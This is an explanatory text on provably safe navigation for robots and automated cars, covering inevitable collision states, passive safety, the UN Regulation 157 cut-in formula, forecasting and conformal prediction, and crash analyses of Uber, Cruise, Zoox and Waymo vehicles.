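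*Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept to Address Provably Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2011) shows what happens when a cautious planner knows only the top speed of the objects around it. The planner has to allow for every place an object could reach, which is a disc that grows with time. A person who can move at 2 m/s and is now 40 m from a parked robot could be touching it in 20 s. The planner must treat the edge of its view in the same way, since anything might come from there. Eventually the discs cover the whole area and no trajectory stays clear of them for ever. Every state, including standing still, then counts as an inevitable collision state, so the test cannot help the planner choose.

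Researchers have proved stronger results in special cases. Bouraine and colleagues cite a proof that a robot moving in three dimensions can always avoid "asteroids" that fly in straight lines at constant speed, if it is faster than they are and does not start in the shadow of one. Another result covers objects that move arbitrarily in a plane, but it requires the robot's top speed to be a multiple of theirs. Both results depend on a speed advantage that a car does not have over other cars.

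#### A horizon that is long enough

Zvi Shiller, co-inventor of the velocity obstacle, proposed calculating how far ahead a planner needs to look. In a talk abstract in a 2010 Inria workshop programme, he describes a minimum time horizon for each obstacle, chosen so that the velocity obstacle contains only inevitable collision states. A shorter horizon would allow some velocities that make a collision unavoidable, and a longer one would forbid velocities from which the robot could still escape.

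The velocity obstacle assumes that the robot holds its present velocity, so the right time limit is the time to collision at the edge of the doomed zone. For the two vehicles approaching at 15 m/s each, that is 90 m divided by 30 m/s, or 3 s. For the two objects in the previous section, approaching at 10 m/s each, the same reasoning gives 2 s, which is why a limit of 1.5 s was too short. In general the limit is (*v* + *w*)/2*a*.

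Shiller's planner must numerically solve a minimum-time problem for each obstacle, and he reports demonstrations in very crowded scenes. His proposal handles the objection that nobody can compute an infinite future well, but it handles uncertainty less well, because the 3 s limit is correct only if the object keeps approaching at 15 m/s. If the object speeds up to 20 m/s, the robot needs a gap of 122.5 m.

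#### Probabilities

In 2010, groups led by Antoine Bautin and Daniel Althoff proposed probabilistic versions of the inevitable collision state. Althoff's group was working with a robot that had to find its way through a pedestrian zone. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, they objected that a strict test finds so many possible inevitable collision states in a crowd that the robot has to stop and wait too often.

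Their method gives each state a probability. It forecasts every person's position as a bell-shaped distribution that spreads out over time, and then tries a set of hard braking manoeuvres in different directions. For each one it estimates the chance that the robot comes to rest without a collision, and it keeps the best:

probability of collision = 1 − highest chance of survival among the manoeuvres

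If the best manoeuvre has a 97% chance of ending without contact, the state's score is 3%. A score of 100% corresponds to an inevitable collision state in the original sense. Because every manoeuvre ends at a standstill, the calculation only has to cover a finite period.

Althoff and colleagues also model how people react to the robot. Each simulated person may try to avoid it with anywhere from no effort to maximum effort, and the score averages over these possibilities. Since nobody in the model is hostile, a reaction can only lower the risk. The calculation therefore includes the kind of help that Fraichard conjectured the museum robots had been getting from visitors. A planner that relies on this help needs an accurate estimate of how many people are paying attention.

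The score is a lower bound, because in each time interval the method counts only the person the robot is most likely to hit. If three people each present an independent 10% risk in the same interval, the true risk is 27%, but the method counts 10%. This seems a serious weakness in crowds, which Althoff and colleagues designed the method to handle. Bouraine and colleagues object more basically that a probabilistic model cannot give a strict guarantee. But their own guarantee also depends on a model, because it assumes a top speed for every object.

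### Passive safety

Bouraine and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee, that the vehicle will be at rest if a collision happens. They call this passive motion safety, a term from earlier work. A state meets this standard if the vehicle has at least one braking manoeuvre that avoids collision until it has stopped. Otherwise, the state is a *braking* inevitable collision state, and a passively safe planner must always keep the vehicle out of such states.

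This removes the problem of the infinite horizon. The planner needs to look ahead only as far as its longest braking manoeuvre, which is 3 s for a vehicle that brakes from 15 m/s at 5 m/s². During those 3 s the vehicle covers 22.5 m and an object approaching at 15 m/s covers 45 m, so a gap of 67.5 m is enough:

| Initial gap | Can the vehicle back away in time? | Can it stop before contact? |
|---|---|---|
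| More than 90 m | Yes | Yes |
| 67.5 m to 90 m | No | Yes |
| Less than 67.5 m | No | No |

At 80 m the vehicle is both passively safe and in an inevitable collision state. By the definition of passive safety, a vehicle at rest is safe even when something is already touching it.

Bouraine and colleagues defend the standard with the motto "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". They also point out that if every moving object kept to it, there would be no collisions, because at least one object must be moving for a collision to happen. The standard's limits are therefore clearest when another moving object ignores it.

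It also depends on being able to stop. A fixed-wing drone would fall if it stopped in the air, so planners for aircraft use other escape manoeuvres, such as circling. Stopping can also leave a vehicle in a dangerous position. In the overtaking example, the car could brake to a halt in the wrong lane if it started braking within the first 3.4 s, but the oncoming car would then have to stop or hit it. Falling back remains possible for longer and clears the lane for the oncoming car.

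#### Crashes in which the other driver kept coming

The Waymo taxi in Los Angeles encountered a driver of this kind in September 2026. The Machine Record published Waymo's account, which is number 30270-16670 in the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The SUV's driver went to hospital with alleged serious injuries.

Waymo states only that the taxi "began to slow to yield", which does not show that the taxi met the standard of passive safety. Waymo gives no speeds or distances, so it is impossible to calculate when the collision became inevitable. The reports may also be incomplete or unverified, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to these data.

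For example, if the SUV was travelling at 25 m/s and the taxi at 10 m/s, bringing the taxi to a complete stop would have roughly halved the energy of the impact but not prevented it. To be sure of stopping in time, the taxi would have had to allow for such a swerve before it began. At 15 m/s each, that means keeping 67.5 m away from every oncoming vehicle, which no car can do on a busy two-way street. A planner therefore has to assume that oncoming drivers will normally stay on their own side, and its guarantee no longer holds when one does not.

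In Atlanta in October 2026, a car travelling at high speed hit an SUV at an intersection, struck a wall and continued into a Waymo vehicle's lane. According to Waymo's report, also from The Machine Record, the Waymo vehicle had already stopped when the car hit its front left side. Two passengers in the car alleged serious injuries. If the report is accurate, passive safety worked as intended and people were still hurt, although the earlier impacts may have caused some or all of the injuries.

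Other Waymo vehicles were hit while waiting at traffic lights, so they had no last-second decision to make. Waymo told the California authorities that an SUV in Los Angeles ran a red light on the wrong side of the road in December 2024, hit another car and then struck the front of a stationary Waymo vehicle. In June 2026, an SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, hit a stopped Waymo vehicle from behind at high speed. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the company's report in The Machine Record.

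These four crashes show that stopping controls only the vehicle's own motion and offers little protection against another driver who does not brake. They cannot be used to estimate how often stopping helps, because a stop that prevents a collision leaves no crash report.

### A legal line for cut-ins

Regulators face a similar problem when they decide which collisions an automated car must avoid. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

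Under its general rule, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a vehicle that cuts in, the regulation attaches a formula. The system must avoid a collision if

time to collision > *v*ᵣ/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v*ᵣ is how much faster the automated car is than the vehicle cutting in. The time to collision is the value at the moment when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Two conditions apply: the other vehicle must keep its forward speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that moment.

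The formula comes from the braking distance, with the speed difference in place of the speed. Braking at 6 m/s² removes a speed difference of *v*ᵣ over a gap of *v*ᵣ²/12. Dividing that gap by *v*ᵣ gives a time to collision of *v*ᵣ/12, and the extra 0.35 s works like a reaction time.

| Speed difference | Minimum time to collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
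| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

In the earlier cut-in example, a car travelling at 20 m/s entered the lane 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. If the slower car's tyre crosses the 0.3 m line at that gap, the time to collision is 1.5 s. Because this is more than 1.18 s, the faster car, if automated, would have to avoid the collision, provided the sideways movement had been visible for long enough.

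With a gap of 11 m, the time to collision is 1.1 s and the specific duty no longer applies, but the collision can still be avoided. After a delay of 0.35 s, the car would need to brake at 6.7 m/s², which good tyres can manage on a dry road. On a wet road where they manage only 4 m/s², even the 15 m gap would be slightly too short. The formula has no term for the road surface, although the regulation separately requires the system to adapt its speed to the weather.

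The formula is therefore best read as a minimum standard. The regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. It allows that a system might not fully succeed outside the stated conditions, for instance if the other driver cuts in and then brakes, but the system must not switch itself off in such cases. An annex gives guidance on which collisions are preventable, based on models of a competent and careful driver.

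An automated car could do better than the formula requires by reacting before the other vehicle has moved visibly for 0.72 s. In the case with the 11 m gap, the other vehicle was still 18.2 m ahead when its visible drift began, if it drifted for exactly 0.72 s. A system that recognised the drift as a lane change at once, with the same delay of 0.35 s, would need to brake at only 3.4 m/s². However, it would have to start braking while the other vehicle might still be wandering within its own lane.

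## Forecasting what other road users will do, and what happens when the forecast is wrong

A car that drifts towards a lane marking may be starting a lane change or only wandering. How soon an automated car should brake for it depends on how likely each is. Most planners get this information from a forecaster, a program that estimates where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds from their recent movements and, usually, a map. The simplest forecasters use one line of arithmetic, while the largest are neural networks with tens of millions of parameters.

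### Constant velocity and sets of manoeuvres

The simplest forecasting method assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and direction, as time to collision does. The method works well for about a second, because a vehicle cannot change its speed much in that time. If a driver starts to brake at 3 m/s², the forecast is off by 1.5 m after 1 s and 13.5 m after 3 s.

A forecaster can allow for such changes by considering several manoeuvres. The one in *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) gives every vehicle six possible futures: continuing unchanged, bending slightly left, bending slightly right, speeding up moderately, braking moderately, or braking hard. The method ignores the road layout, so a predicted path can run through a building.

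Neural networks learn from recordings how traffic scenes tend to develop. They can account for lanes, traffic lights and other road users, and most predict several paths, each with a probability. Bouzidi and colleagues compared such networks with the simpler methods in 50 scenes where two road users had to react to each other, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. The errors below are for forecasts reaching 6 s ahead. For methods that gave six paths, the error is for the path closest to what happened.

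| Forecaster | Average error | Error at the end | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, one path | 2.93 m | 8.22 m | 0.3 ms |
| Six manoeuvres | 1.52 m | 4.00 m | 1 ms |
| Wayformer, a neural network, six paths | 0.87 m | 1.95 m | 21 ms |

Some of the improvement between the first two rows comes from having six attempts instead of one. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and between them the network halves the error at the end.

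### Learned forecasts and their probabilities

Recent forecasting models borrow heavily from language models. The model in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) estimates the probability of each small movement a road user might make next, picks one, and repeats this for every road user until it has complete paths. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes models that forecast and plan together, trained on about 500,000 hours of driving. Their performance improved as a power law of the amount of computing used. Under a power law, each doubling of computing brings a similar percentage improvement, so each further gain requires a larger increase in computing than the last.

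Collecting more data does not change the fact that each training scene contains only one future (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Mode-as-Sequence*). If a driver gave way at a junction, the recording cannot show that another driver might have gone first. A network trained to match all six of its predicted paths to the recording would learn to produce six nearly identical paths.

The usual solution is winner-take-all training, which corrects only the path closest to the recorded one and leaves the others free to cover different behaviour. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that this makes the probabilities unreliable. Many networks generate 64 candidate paths and keep about six, and this training tends to split one manoeuvre among many of the candidates.

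Suppose 60% of drivers at a junction go straight on and 40% turn right. If a forecast splits the 60% evenly among twelve similar paths and the 40% evenly between two, each straight path gets 5% and each right turn gets 20%. The two highest-ranked paths are then both right turns, although most drivers go straight. Wu and colleagues merge similar paths and add up their probabilities, which would rank going straight first in this example. Their corrections improved the forecasts of several existing networks without retraining them.

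Zhou and colleagues instead change how the network generates paths, so that each one takes account of those before it and can cover behaviour they miss. A version of this method won Waymo's 2025 challenge for predicting interactions. Its confidence scores do not have to add up to 100%, because Zhou and colleagues consider their order sufficient for planning. That may be true if a planner only needs the most likely path, but calculating the probability of a collision requires real probabilities.

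Forecasting is also harder when road users interact, because what each one does depends on the other. Suppose two cars approach a gap that is wide enough for one, and each has a 50% chance of going first. A planner that treats the two forecasts as independent would assign a 25% chance to both cars entering the gap and a 25% chance to both waiting. In reality, one nearly always gives way. A joint forecast avoids this error by assigning probabilities to combinations of actions, such as "the first car goes and the second waits".

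### Forecasts of occupied space

Some models forecast which parts of the surroundings will be occupied, without predicting a path for each object. *GEM* (2026) takes a series of past camera images and produces three-dimensional maps, one for each future moment. Each small cell in a map is labeled with its predicted contents.

The main advantage is that the model can represent an object of unfamiliar shape without first deciding whether it is a car or a cyclist. The drawback is that the cells do not show which object they belong to. For example, a 30% chance of something in each of two lanes could mean one car that may choose either lane or two separate cars.

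*COME* (2025) distinguishes ordinary occupancy forecasts, which usually cover a short time and leave out the vehicle's own future path, from "world models", which include that path. According to *MemAnchorWorld* (2026), world models that build each forecast on the previous one can gradually lose details of the original scene.

Planners can also allow for every position people could physically reach, instead of guessing what they will do. But Bouraine and colleagues showed that those positions eventually cover the whole area.

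### How researchers score forecasts

The most common score is average displacement error, the distance between the forecast and actual positions averaged over the forecast period:

average displacement error = (1/*T*) · Σ |forecast position − actual position|

where the sum runs over *T* moments. Final displacement error uses only the last moment. When a forecaster gives several paths, the usual versions, minADE and minFDE, use the path with the smallest error. Miss rate is the share of cases in which no path comes close enough. *CAMNet* (2025) sets the limit at 2 m, while Waymo's challenge varies it with the scene.

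These scores treat errors in all directions as equally serious. Suppose a car in the next lane moves into the planner's lane over 3 s. One forecaster predicts the lane change but overestimates the car's speed by 1.6 m/s. Another predicts the speed exactly but expects the car to stay in its lane.

| Time | Error of the forecast with the lane change | Error of the forecast without it |
|---|---|---|
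| 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 1.6 m | 0.3 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.4 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 s | 3.2 m | 2.0 m |
| 2.5 s | 4.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 3 s | 4.8 m | 3.5 m |
| Average | 2.8 m | 1.6 m |

The forecast without the lane change has lower average and final errors. But a planner using it would not brake, whereas the other forecast would at least show a car coming into the vehicle's lane.

Choosing the best of six paths also relies on hindsight. If a car turns right, a forecaster that gave the turn a probability of 1% can still get a perfect minFDE. But the planner had to act before the turn, and would probably have ignored such an unlikely path. *Relative Position Matters* (2025) uses a score that adds (1 − *π*)² to the final error, where *π* is the probability given to the best path. The penalty is 0.98 if *π* is 1% and 0.16 if it is 60%. The difference is equivalent to 0.82 m of error, which is small compared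 with the consequences of missing a turn.

Good results in easy scenes can hide a forecaster's failures in difficult ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes simple error scores as often sufficient on highways and similar roads, where road users interact little. In the comparison by Bouzidi and colleagues, Wayformer's final error was 1.23 m over a large set of driving scenes and 1.95 m over the 50 interactive ones.

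Benchmarks usually require one forecast per scene, but a vehicle on the road needs a new one many times a second. If the most likely path alternates between a left turn and a right turn, the planner may change its plan each time. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how far each forecast moved between updates. The learned forecasts moved roughly two to six times as much as those of the two simpler methods, though the simpler methods were less accurate. This instability may help explain why better scores did not always lead to better driving in their tests.

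### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. When it gives a 70% chance that a car will pull out, the car should pull out about 70% of the time. If the car pulls out only 40% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident, and a planner that relies on it will underestimate the risk of actions that are safe only if the car pulls out.

Calibration is necessary for calculating risk, but it does not make a forecast informative. Suppose 95% of the cars in a right-turn lane do turn right. A forecaster that always gives a 95% chance of turning is perfectly calibrated for these cars, but it cannot distinguish a car slowing for the corner from one speeding up. A better forecaster would give the first car perhaps a 99% chance and the second 30%.

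### Conformal prediction

Engineers can also turn past errors into a safety margin. Conformal prediction does this without assuming that the forecaster is accurate or that its errors follow a bell curve. For a margin that should be large enough 90% of the time, the steps are:

1. Take 99 recorded cases that played no part in training the forecaster.
2. In each case, find the largest distance between the forecast path and the actual one.
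3. Sort the 99 distances from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 90th. If it is 1.8 m, the radius is 1.8 m.
5. Draw a tube of that radius around the next forecast path, and plan to stay clear of all of it.

The next case will produce a hundredth error. If nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th in size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original errors. So the tube contains the next path with a probability of at least 90%.

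For *N* past errors and an allowed failure rate *α*, the method uses the error with rank

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 errors and *α* = 0.1, this gives 100 · 0.9 = 90. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, show how a planner can use the result. If it normally keeps 2 m between its own position and a pedestrian's, and the radius is 1.8 m, it has to stay 3.8 m away from the forecast position.

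The guarantee still holds when the forecaster is poor, but the tube has to be wide, which may leave the vehicle no room to move. High confidence also requires a lot of data. With 99 past errors, the strongest possible guarantee is 99%, and the tube must be wide enough to cover the largest of those errors. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 past errors, and a guarantee of no more than one failure in a million needs at least 999,999.

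The guarantee applies to an average over many cases. If 80% of cases are easy and the tube covers 99% of those but only 54% of the difficult ones, total coverage is still 90%. The 90% is also an average over the possible sets of past cases. With one fixed set of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points in either direction.

A single tube works better for small deviations from one path than for a choice between separate manoeuvres. If a car may turn or go straight, a tube around the turn has to be very wide to include both paths. If only 5% of cars go straight, a 90% tube can leave out the straight path entirely.

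#### When the vehicle changes the data

The argument assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the hundred cases is equally likely. A tube calibrated on dry summer roads may therefore fail in snow. The vehicle's own actions can also break the assumption, because people react to them. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Data on such crossings are not exchangeable with a new case in which the car accelerates.

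The planner needs the radius to choose a plan, but the plan affects how people move and therefore which radius is correct. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) avoids this circularity by assuming that the robot does not influence the obstacles, an assumption the paper describes as common in robot planning.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who veered away from an approaching car, using a forecaster that did not account for this reaction. They wanted a tube around the forecast path to contain 90% of the pedestrian's actual paths. With a fixed radius of about 0.54 m, the tube contained almost none of them. When they adjusted the radius over several rounds, it settled at about 0.78 m and the tube met the target. The failure with the fixed radius was less dangerous than such low coverage would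 usually be, because a pedestrian who leaves the tube by moving away from the car does not cause a collision.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, found that the error can be in either direction. They simulated vehicles that reacted to each other, and compared calibrating once with calibrating over four rounds. Both methods used the same total number of calibration cases, but in the second they retrained the forecaster and recalculated the radii after each round. A run counted as successful if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 s and there were no collisions.

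| Test | Positions outside the tube: allowed | Calibrated once | Calibrated in rounds | Successful runs, once | Successful runs, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 90.5% | 97% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 7.1% | 88.5% | 97% |

With two vehicles, the single calibration made the tubes far too wide. The vehicles never collided, but they sometimes blocked each other until time ran out. With three vehicles, it made the tubes much too narrow.

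Repeating the calibration works only if the radii eventually stop changing. In the three-vehicle test, a version without retraining had a miss rate slightly above the allowed 10%, and its radii began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran it for longer. On public roads, the early rounds would also involve real people before the radius was right.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues try to protect those early rounds by adding a margin before the vehicle adopts a new plan:

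new radius = latest calibrated radius + *β* · (change in the vehicle's plan)

Here *β* limits how far other people's paths can shift when the vehicle changes its commands by a given amount. The method must start from a safe radius, so the first one is very large. In a test with simulated drones, the radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m in five rounds while coverage stayed above 90%. The guarantee fails if *β* is set too low, and nobody can measure exactly how strongly other road users will react to a car.

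### Forecasts that depend on the vehicle's own action

A forecaster can include these reactions by making action-dependent forecasts, which, unlike ordinary ones, take into account what the vehicle itself does. For example, it can predict where another driver will be in 3 s if the vehicle pulls out now. The planner can then use a separate forecast for each trajectory it is considering. In the overtaking example, the slower driver may speed up because someone is passing, so the forecast for overtaking should differ from the forecast for staying behind.

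*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) applies the idea to robots among pedestrians. The method simulates how people would respond to the robot's plan, recalculates the conformal radii, and refines the plan. Some occupancy models do something similar for whole scenes, such as the one in *Vision-Centric 4D Occupancy Forecasting and Planning via Implicit Residual World Models* (2025), which predicts how the surroundings will develop given the vehicle's action, then plans from that prediction.

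The approach takes more computing. If a planner compares twelve trajectories, as Zeng and colleagues' does, and each forecast takes 21 ms, running the forecasts one after another would take about a quarter of a second. Running them in parallel would be faster but needs more hardware.

A more serious problem is that recordings do not show causes. Human drivers usually pull out when they see that the car behind is already slowing down. A forecaster trained on such scenes may learn that the other car slows after a driver pulls out, and a planner could then wrongly treat pulling out as the cause of the braking. An ordinary forecast has the opposite weakness. It leaves out other people's normal cooperation, so a planner can wait a long time for a gap that a human driver would create by edging forward.

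### Three crashes

In each of three crashes, the vehicle detected the other road user shortly before impact but chose a manoeuvre that depended on a wrong forecast.

#### Uber, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US safety board, reconstructed the vehicle's forecasts from its data. The vehicle used an older kind of forecasting system, which classified an object, gave it a typical goal, such as following its lane, and predicted its path from that goal and its past positions, known as its tracking history.

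Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the tracking history. It needed at least two observations under the same label to work out which way the object was moving, and the label kept changing:

| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the left |
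| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two previous forecasts |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Continues along the SUV's lane |

None of these forecasts showed her crossing the road. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A constant-velocity forecast that kept her earlier positions would probably have done better, because it would have projected her path across the lanes.

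At 1.5 s before impact, the SUV's system planned to steer right around the pedestrian, which it had detected as an object and predicted would stay still. She kept walking to the right, and 0.3 s later the manoeuvre was no longer possible. The system then held back its brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After that second, the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed not to use emergency braking when that could only make a collision less severe. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

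If the system had also forecast that she might keep crossing, it would have needed to brake early. Uber's normal limits were 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for its rate of change. Within those limits, the brakes take 1.4 s to reach full strength, and a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop. The SUV covered that distance in 2.1 s. A correct forecast at any time from 5.5 to 2.5 s before impact would therefore have left enough room to stop without emergency braking, but by 1.5 s it was too late.

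After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, treat crossing between junctions as a possible goal, and remove the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the revised system predicted the crossing and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the time of the original impact.

A simpler system might also have prevented the death. The SUV's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. Volvo simulated that braking with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Braking began 1.4 s before impact and avoided the collision in 17 cases, often by slowing the car just enough for her to get past. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph. The crash also had causes unrelated to forecasting. The operator, who was meant to take over in an emergency, spent most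 of the last six seconds looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

#### Cruise, 2022

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without a signal to hold it back. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes an oncoming car doing about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's system predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard in the middle of its turn. The other car then left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

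Cruise defended the decision, arguing that a car in a right-turn lane could reasonably be expected to turn right. It said that its own car faced a danger either way, and that braking was the less risky option because it avoided a severe front-end impact. Police found in their report that the other driver was most at fault.

The argument can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the other car goes straight. If we assume that braking leads to a collision only when it goes straight, and continuing leads to one only when it turns, then braking is the lesser risk when

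*p* · (harm of a side impact) < (1 − *p*) · (harm of a front-end impact)

If the front-end impact would be three times as harmful, braking is the better choice as long as *p* is below 75%. So Cruise could be right about the choice even if its forecast had given the second future a substantial probability, and adding that future to the forecast would not by itself have changed the decision.

However, the other car's speed was evidence against a turn. Taking a corner with a radius of 12 m at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) requires a sideways acceleration of 17.9²/12, or about 27 m/s², far more than tyres can provide. To slow to a more normal 7 m/s, the car would have to brake at 4 m/s² for about 34 m before the corner. If it is closer than that and still doing 40 mph, it is increasingly likely to go straight on as it approaches, whatever lane it is in. Cruise's report gives no distances, so we cannot tell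 whether this evidence was available in time.

Predicting the second future would have been most useful before the turn began. A car that waits at the edge of the oncoming lanes is safe whether the other driver turns or goes straight, and waiting delays it by a few seconds. Once the car is in the middle of the intersection, the right action depends on what the other driver does. Some planners prepare a separate continuation for each future and delay choosing between them.

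Cruise said this was the only such event in over 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. That is a good record for the manoeuvre, but it does not show how well the forecaster handled speeding cars in turning lanes, because Cruise did not report how many of the turns involved one. Average scores also barely reflect a single large error. If the forecast was 20 m out in this case, it would have raised the average error over all the turns by less than 0.2 mm.

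After the crash, Cruise stopped its driverless cars from making such turns until it had updated the software. The company concluded that the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. Cruise wrote in an earlier version of the filing, its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), that it had filed the recall in deference to NHTSA and to make the event more transparent.

#### Zoox, 2025

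On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction". It could occur when the robotaxi was travelling above 40 mph and another vehicle crept out of a driveway towards its lane, then stopped.

The robotaxi predicted that the car would continue into the lane. According to the Reuters journalist David Shepardson, the robotaxi slowed down and steered to the right. This would have made sense if the car had pulled out and left the space behind it empty. Instead, the car stopped in the shoulder lane to give way. The robotaxi then braked hard but could not avoid a collision.

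| Robotaxi's action | The other car pulls out | The other car stops at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Continues in its lane at full speed | Collision likely | Safe |
| Steers right to pass behind | Safe | Collision |
| Brakes early and stays in its lane | Safe if there is room to stop | Safe, with a short delay |

Early braking is the only one of these actions that can work whether or not the car pulls out, which makes this case different from Cruise's left turn. The probabilities also matter more here. If the forecast is a 98% chance that the car will pull out, steering right seems to carry a 2% risk of collision, and the planner may choose it to avoid a delay. If the forecast is only 70%, the apparent risk is 30% and braking is clearly better. Better calibration might therefore have prevented the crash even if the most likely path had stayed the same.

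How unreasonable the forecast was depends on how the other car moved, which Zoox has described inconsistently. In the recall report, it referred to vehicles that edge forward. In a public statement quoted by Quartz, it said the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. A driver who approaches quickly is more likely to pull out, so the forecast was more reasonable if the public statement is accurate.

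Zoox paused its driverless cars after the crash. Two days later, before it had finished the software update, it let them return to areas where they would stay below 40 mph. The lower speed made a wrong forecast less dangerous, though it did not make the forecasts more accurate. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² takes 4.5 s and 40 m to stop. At 30 mph it takes 3.4 s and about 22 m, so it can wait longer to see what the other driver does. Zoox installed the update on all its vehicles by 17 April and later recalled the software on 270 of them.

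## Adding up risk along a planned path

A planner has to choose between whole manoeuvres, so it needs to combine the forecast chances of collision at each future moment into one number per manoeuvre. These chances can't simply be added, because a vehicle can have its first collision only once. The usual solution comes from survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

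### Hazard rate and survival

The hazard rate *h*(*t*) is the probability per second of a collision at time *t*, provided none has happened before. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that the vehicle gets through to time *t* without a collision. Over a short interval Δ*t*, that chance shrinks by the fraction *h*(*t*) · Δ*t*:

*S*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *S*(*t*) · (1 − *h*(*t*) · Δ*t*)

*S* starts at 1. As the intervals get shorter, the repeated multiplication becomes an exponential:

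*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) d*u*)

For a plan that lasts *T* seconds, the probability of a collision is 1 − *S*(*T*). If the integral is small, the probability is nearly equal to it. For example, an integral of 0.04 gives a probability of 3.9%, but an integral of 2 gives 86%.

Severity enters through *C*(*t*), the harm that a collision at time *t* would do:

expected harm = ∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) · *S*(*t*) · *C*(*t*) d*t*

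The product *h* · *S* is the probability per second that the first collision happens at that moment.

*Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (Eggert and Puphal, 2023) applies survival analysis to driving. Its hazard rate rises exponentially as the predicted distance between two vehicles shrinks, and other dangers, such as losing control in a bend, can add their own rates. The paper leaves out severity, but a related planner in *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (2023) includes the damage from both collisions and loss of control in bends.

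Eggert and Puphal tested the method on 14 real crashes from a German accident study. They also altered each crash to make a near miss and a harmless encounter, which gave 28 cases without a collision. Every measure used the same constant-velocity forecast and raised an alarm when its risk value passed 0.7.

| Measure | Warning before a crash, same road | Warning before a crash, junction | False alarms in 28 cases |
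|---|---|---|---|
| Time and distance of closest approach | 0.47 s | 0.45 s | 13 |
| Highest collision risk at any single moment | 1.36 s | 0.85 s | 15 |
| Survival analysis | 1.46 s | 1.14 s | 3 |

The differences come from how each measure turned the forecast into a number. The sample had only 14 crashes, and Eggert and Puphal set the parameters using the near misses, so the margin may be smaller on new data.

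### Passing or waiting

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry and can pass now or wait. If it passes, its hazard rate is 0 for 4 s, while the oncoming traffic is far away, and then 0.05 per second for another 4 s. If it waits, the rate is 0.005 per second for all 8 s, because the driver behind might run into it.

| Choice | Hazard rate now | Integral over 8 s | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
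| Pass | 0 | 4 · 0.05 = 0.2 | 18.1% |
| Wait | 0.005 per second | 8 · 0.005 = 0.04 | 3.9% |

Over the full 8 s, passing is more than four times as likely as the alternative to end in a collision. A planner that evaluated only the present scene would still choose to pass, because passing is the option with no immediate danger.

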